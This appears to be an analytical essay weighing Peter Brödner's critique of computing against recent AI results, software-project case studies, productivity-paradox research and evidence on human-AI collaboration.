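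On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's language model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed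 it with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Nobody had thought of this proof before. Brödner could answer that people designed Claude's training and wrote the mathematics it was trained on. That is true, but if this is what his claim means, it no longer limits what a computer can find. Alpöge's part makes it hard to tell how many of the main ideas came from Claude, so the proof is not a clear test of machine creativity. It does not break Gödel's limit either. The whole proof fits inside a formal system, so the limit did not matter for this problem.

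### Judging which research is worth doing

A computer can check a proof written in Lean, which makes mathematics an unusually good subject for AI. Choosing a promising research project is closer to the expert judgment Brödner has in mind, because nobody can check the choice straight away and experts struggle to explain it.

In August 2026 Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and they estimated that humans would agree 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).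 Two scored close to chance and one below it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares a much larger sample, more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents, with the papers of human research communities in four areas of computing. The agents fell well short, and were better at finding the directions a community was working in than at turning them into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. The comparison measures how closely the agents resemble human researchers, so an agent would score lower for having a better idea than everyone else's.

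These results fit Brödner's view best. They show a gap in current models but not its cause. One possible cause is that good research judgment leaves few records a model could learn from. Journals seldom publish the ideas that researchers considered and dropped, and it can take years to find out whether a project was worth doing.

### Signals without meaning

Brödner's argument about meaning rests on Peirce's account of signs and does not depend on how well a system performs. As Brödner explains it, a sign relates a physical carrier, the object it stands for, and the meaning that someone gives to this pairing in a particular situation. If a worker ties a tag reading "SCRAP" to a cracked housing, the tag is the carrier and the housing is the object. The dispatcher takes the sign to mean that the part must not leave the factory, while an apprentice may take it to mean that there is something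 to practise on.

When the worker enters "SCRAP" into the stock program, the program receives only the carrier, as a pattern of electrical signals. It compares this pattern with others and reduces the stock by one. Somebody then reads the new figure and gives it a meaning again. Brödner thinks language models work the same way. They turn words into numbers and calculate which words are likely to follow, so their output suggests meaning where there are only statistical relations between carriers.

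Even if Brödner is right that there is no meaning inside the computer, the stock figure is still correct, so the lack of meaning does not prevent good results. His own example of machine translation shows this better, because translators have to preserve meaning and he accepts that adaptive systems can translate simple texts. Similarly, Lean checks the form of each step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof is valid whether or not Claude understood anything about prime numbers.

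Conversely, good results do not show that a system understands. The support agents and their customers could supply the meaning of the assistant's suggestions, just as mathematicians can supply the meaning of the proof. A network's internal activity is better evidence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. The model had evidently formed something like a picture of the game, which is more than a record of which moves tend to follow each other.

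This weakens Brödner's claim that such systems contain only relations between carriers, because the internal pattern also corresponds to the objects that the moves are about. But that correspondence is not enough for meaning in his account, where meaning comes from taking part in a shared practice in which people have purposes and can misunderstand and correct one another. An Othello model takes part in no such practice. Neither the Alice puzzles nor the Riemann proof shows whether a language model that works with people every day could come to do so.

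## Why does Brödner think computers in organizations so often disappoint?

The 2026 chapter is mostly about the ordinary programs that companies and public authorities use to plan production, keep accounts or allocate places, rather than language models. Brödner accepts that computers have been very successful in machine control, engineering design and spreadsheets. But he thinks computer projects meant to support knowledge work fail unusually often. Knowledge work is cooperative work that people do mainly with signs, such as planning, designing and administering.

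### From a practice to a program

Brödner describes three steps from work to software, which he takes from Urs Andelfinger's 1997 study of how developers find out what a system should do. An invented example is a planner in a machine factory who promises customers delivery dates.

In the first step, the people involved describe in precise words the practice they want. The planner explains that she checks the stock, looks for a free slot on the machines and adds a few days for transport. She doesn't mention that she always rings one foundry before she believes its dates, because to her this hardly counts as part of the job. Brödner thinks interests and power influence every such model, so the description also depends on who had the most say in it.

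The developers then remove meanings that depend on the situation, leaving only standard operations and the conditions for them. For example, urgency becomes a code from 1 to 3. The planner knew that one customer writes "urgent" on every order and another only when a production line has stopped, but both customers' urgent orders now get code 1.

Finally, programmers turn this formal model into algorithms and data structures, and a compiler translates them into machine code, which no longer has any connection with orders and customers. Someone then has to read the date on the screen and decide whether to promise it. To decide sensibly, they need some idea of how the program arrived at that date.

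Software also has to leave things out to be useful, because a program that treated every order as a special case could not plan anything. Brödner therefore has to explain why developers so often leave out the wrong things, and he gives three reasons.

Modelling a practice changes it. Once the factory introduces the program, sales staff may enter code 1 for everything to get earlier dates, and the developers' model then describes a way of working that no longer exists. Brödner sees this as the real reason requirements keep changing mid-project, which annoys developers.

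Developers and workers also know little about each other's fields. The planner doesn't know that her phone calls might matter to a programmer, and the programmer has never heard of the foundry.

Managers also underestimate the work of appropriation, in which people learn what the new functions do and rebuild their routines around them. In complex projects, this often takes more time and money than developing the software.

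Brödner supports this with case studies of production-planning systems from his former institute in Gelsenkirchen. Seven out of ten companies treated the new system as a purely technical matter. They fixed the requirements once at the start and gave little thought to how people would use it. Their projects ran well over budget, while productivity, stocks and lead times barely improved. A small minority reorganized the work first, involved the staff and did very well. These results are consistent with his account, although companies that reorganize well are probably better managed in other ways too. They are harder to reconcile with his 2026 chapter, which counts the same type of system among the successes.

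His figures on failed projects are weaker. He cites the Standish Group, a consultancy that classed about 20 per cent of more than 50,000 software projects as complete failures, 53 per cent as partial failures and 27 per cent as successes. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) that Standish judges projects largely by their original estimates, so a good project with an optimistic budget counts as a partial failure. Khaled El Emam and Günes Koru, whom Brödner also cites, put the share of cancelled or unsuccessful projects at 26 to 34 per cent in *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (2008). It is also unclear whether software is as exceptional as he thinks. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) that almost nine out of ten large transport projects cost more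 than planned.

### The nursery places in Münster

Brödner gives the example of the "Kita-Navigator", software that the city of Münster installed in 2022 to assign every child an offer of a nursery place. Parents soon noticed that siblings, who had usually got places at the same nursery, no longer did. Others complained that the hours offered were not the hours they had asked for. The youth welfare office stopped the system. According to Brödner, both the protests and the supposed "system error" took the office by surprise.

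The software used an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In one version, every child first applies to the nursery the family likes best. Each nursery provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the others. The rejected children apply to their next choice, and a nursery can now replace a child it was keeping with one it ranks higher. This continues until no rejected child has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning that no child and nursery would both prefer each other to what they have.

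Brödner writes that this algorithm is known to be unable to handle conditions such as keeping siblings together. He blames the people in charge, who believed in the computer's "magic" abilities and did not analyse how places should be allocated.

He is probably right about the analysis but too critical of the algorithm. If a child already attends a nursery, the nursery can rank the younger sibling higher, and school districts such as Boston have used this rule with the same algorithm. Developers can treat a 25-hour place and a 45-hour place as separate options. The difficult case is two siblings who apply at the same time and want to stay together. In 1984, Alvin Roth showed that a stable solution may not exist in the similar case of married couples looking for hospital jobs. Still, the American programme that assigns young doctors to hospitals has long used an extended version of the algorithm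 that handles couples in practice.

The case also has little to do with the limits of tacit knowledge, because "keep siblings together" is a rule anyone can state. It supports Brödner's more modest advice to ask the people who know the work. A few nursery heads would very likely have spotted the problem if they had looked at a trial run with the previous year's applications.

### Developing in small steps

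Brödner's remedy goes back to his 2009 paper "The Misery of Digital Organisations". Developers, managers and users should first agree on what the project is for and learn enough of each other's language to discuss the work. They then build a small part of the system, try it in daily use, evaluate it and decide what to do next. If a step fails, they can undo it and keep the improvements from earlier steps. This requires trust, a project manager with enough power to protect the procedure, and software made of modules that programmers can change separately.

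Many software developers now use "agile methods", which means they work in short cycles. Brödner says these methods have had considerable success where companies apply them consistently. But he thinks managers often fall back into old habits because they can't know in advance where the process will lead, and they experience that as a loss of control.

Jun He and William King combined the results of earlier studies in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008) and found that involving users had small to moderate benefits. It improved people's attitudes to a system more than it improved productivity. Small steps also suit some projects better than others. For example, a city can test nursery allocation on old applications, but it cannot easily use one procedure for half the families and another for the rest.

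### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists had expected computers to raise labour productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work, much as earlier machines had.

In "Das Produktivitätsparadoxon der Computertechnik", an essay in the 2023 collection, Brödner argues that Solow's remark still holds. American spending on computers rose from less than 10 billion dollars a year around 1970 to more than 200 billion in 1990. Over the same period, productivity kept growing in manufacturing but stagnated in services. Overall productivity growth rose from about 1 to 2.3 per cent a year in the mid-1990s, but returned to about 1 per cent after 2005 and later fell clearly below that. His data, which end in 2018, look broadly similar for the other large Western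 economies and Japan.

Brödner admits that too many things influence national productivity for anyone to isolate the effect of computers in these figures. Growth might have been even slower without computers. In another essay in the collection, he overstates the slowdown, writing that productivity has sunk to its level before the industrial revolution. He must mean its growth rate, since he also says productivity has risen at least twentyfold since 1850.

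Data on individual companies are more informative. Brödner reproduces a chart by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2000) of 400 large American firms. Some firms were about four times as productive as others, and spending on computers explained little of the difference. Related studies found clear gains where firms also gave teams more authority to decide, reorganized their work and trained their staff. These changes usually cost several times as much as the hardware and software.

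Brödner concludes that productivity comes from reorganizing work, not from faster computers. He adds that people often use up the time they save. An engineer who once calculated the strength of one design by hand may now have a computer test twenty. This plausibly explains why engineering departments have not shrunk, but the extra testing is worthwhile if it leads to a better design.

### Mismeasurement, delay and the 1990s

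A rival explanation is that statisticians miss part of what computers achieve. They can count a bank's staff hours more easily than they can measure the value of withdrawing money at midnight. This may explain some of Solow's original puzzle, because services such as banking bought a large share of the computers, but it does not explain the slowdown after 2005. Chad Syverson calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that, to account for it, about three trillion dollars a year of output would have to be missing from the statistics, far more than any estimate of the value of free internet services. Productivity also did not slow more in countries that used computers more.

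A stronger alternative explanation is that the gains from computers are delayed. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Factory owners at first used one large motor to drive the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

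Delay can also distort the statistics. Suppose 100 employees make 1,000 units a year, or ten each. The firm buys new software, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work while the other 90 make 900 units. Measured productivity falls to nine units per employee. The next year all 100 are back and make 1,100 units, so it rises to eleven. The statistics show a loss and then a 22 per cent gain, but the firm has really become 10 per cent more productive. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). It fits well with Brynjolfsson and Hitt's earlier finding, in *Computing Productivity* (2003), that the gains from computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one.

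Brödner and the economists who think the gains from computers are only delayed agree that those gains depend on reorganization and training. The economists expect firms to learn over time, but Brödner thinks most keep making the same mistake.

The American productivity revival of the late 1990s is therefore a problem for him. He dismisses it by citing a McKinsey Global Institute study that traced the whole jump to six industries, mainly wholesale and retail, and he says these changes had only a limited connection with computers. But the six also included computer manufacturing, semiconductors and telecommunications, and the large retailers relied heavily on computers to manage stock. Kevin Stiroh, the source of Brödner's 2.3 per cent figure, found in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002) that the industries using computers most intensively had gained the most.

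Later evidence is more mixed. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign of lasting gains from computers in American manufacturing outside the computer industry. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned firms in Europe got more out of computers than other firms there, apparently because of how they managed people. This supports Brödner's view that organization matters, but the management practices they studied were stricter rules for promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff, which are not what he has in mind.

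### AI and productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has picked up again. In February 2026, before the official figures for the year were complete, Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that productivity had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He saw this as the upward part of the J-curve. One good year is not much evidence, and the national figures cannot show how much of the increase was due to AI.

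*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers are consistent with both delayed gains and Brödner's pessimism, and AI has improved a great deal since most of these firms started using it.

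Codreanu and colleagues, of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

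If finding a hypothesis takes a fifth of a project's time and testing it takes the rest, a tool that makes the first part instantaneous lets a laboratory finish at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many projects. To do better, the laboratory needs more equipment, faster tests or a better way of choosing what to test. This fits Brödner's point that a tool brings benefits only when the work around it changes, although the laboratory may lack equipment rather than tacit skill.

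The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. When Joel Becker and colleagues tested experienced programmers with the AI tools of early 2025, the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer than they did without them.

### Sharing knowledge

Companies also buy computers to make one employee's knowledge available to others. In the late 1990s Brödner worked on this with the economist Ernst Helmstädter under the heading *Wissensteilung*, which is German for both dividing knowledge and sharing it. The idea comes from Friedrich Hayek. Helmstädter (2000) explains in *Wissensteilung* that Hayek asked how a society can use knowledge scattered among millions of people, and answered that it can do so through prices. If a mine floods and copper becomes more expensive, manufacturers everywhere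 use less of it without knowing about the flood.

Prices do not help much inside a company, where people have to cooperate. In *Strategische Wissensnetze*, the record of an October 1999 workshop, Brödner, Hamburg and Schmidtke argue that passing on and appropriating knowledge takes more effort as knowledge grows and becomes more specialized. Databases and networks can serve as infrastructure for this, but they disappoint if the company does not also learn to work differently. In the same volume, Helmstädter describes two ways knowledge spreads. An apprentice can pick up a skill directly from a teacher, or someone can make the knowledge explicit for a reader, who then has to fit it into a new situation. Brödner returned to the subject in *Wissensteilung und Wissenstransformation* (2010), written for a volume on the economics of the knowledge society.

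This is a good explanation of why so many company databases fill up with reports that nobody reads. It may apply less to language models. The support assistant that passed on the best agents' replies did some of the work of fitting those replies to the situation itself, because it suggested an answer for the customer waiting at that moment.

### The strain of working with unreliable systems

Brödner expects adaptive systems, his name for neural networks, to put experts under a new kind of stress. His essay on the subject, in the 2023 collection, uses a model in which stress comes from contradictions between what a job demands, the rules people have to follow and the resources they can use. Whether something is a resource depends on the situation. A colleague's advice usually helps, but it can be a disruption an hour before a deadline.

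A doctor with a diagnostic system may face several such contradictions. She has to deliver good results quickly, but cannot tell whether the system's suggestion is right. If the system reacts differently to cases that look alike to her, she cannot learn when to rely on it. And if something goes wrong, she may get the blame. Brödner therefore advises against using adaptive systems for skilled work until they can explain their results. He also wants employees to have the right to ignore results that nobody can explain.

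Researchers have tested the stress model on project work with conventional software. Brödner infers that it applies to adaptive systems. This inference, like his objection to uncertain results, is much stronger where people cannot easily check the results.

Brödner also worries, following Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that while an automatic system works, people lose the skill they need to step in when it fails. This worry has better support. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed. The support agents, by contrast,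 stayed faster when their assistant broke down, so whether people lose or gain skill seems to depend on the task and on how they use the tool.

### Intelligence augmentation and the chess example

Brödner wants developers to aim for intelligence augmentation, in which computers support and extend human skill instead of imitating or replacing it. People would contribute intuition, creativity and judgment, while computers would do fast calculations.

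The best-known example of such a partnership comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, played a match the following year in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

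That was true in 2005, but chess programs kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, winning 28 and drawing 72. A person who overrules a modern program during a game nearly always makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, almost all top-level games now end in draws, which leaves little room for people to improve on the machine.

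Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it does not settle what will happen in a planning office, but a broader comparison points the same way. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The performance case for augmentation therefore weakens, task by task, as AI systems improve.

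Brödner's second reason is that he wants work in which people can develop their abilities, regardless of who performs better. A factory might accept slightly worse delivery dates from its planner so that someone still knows which foundry to ring.
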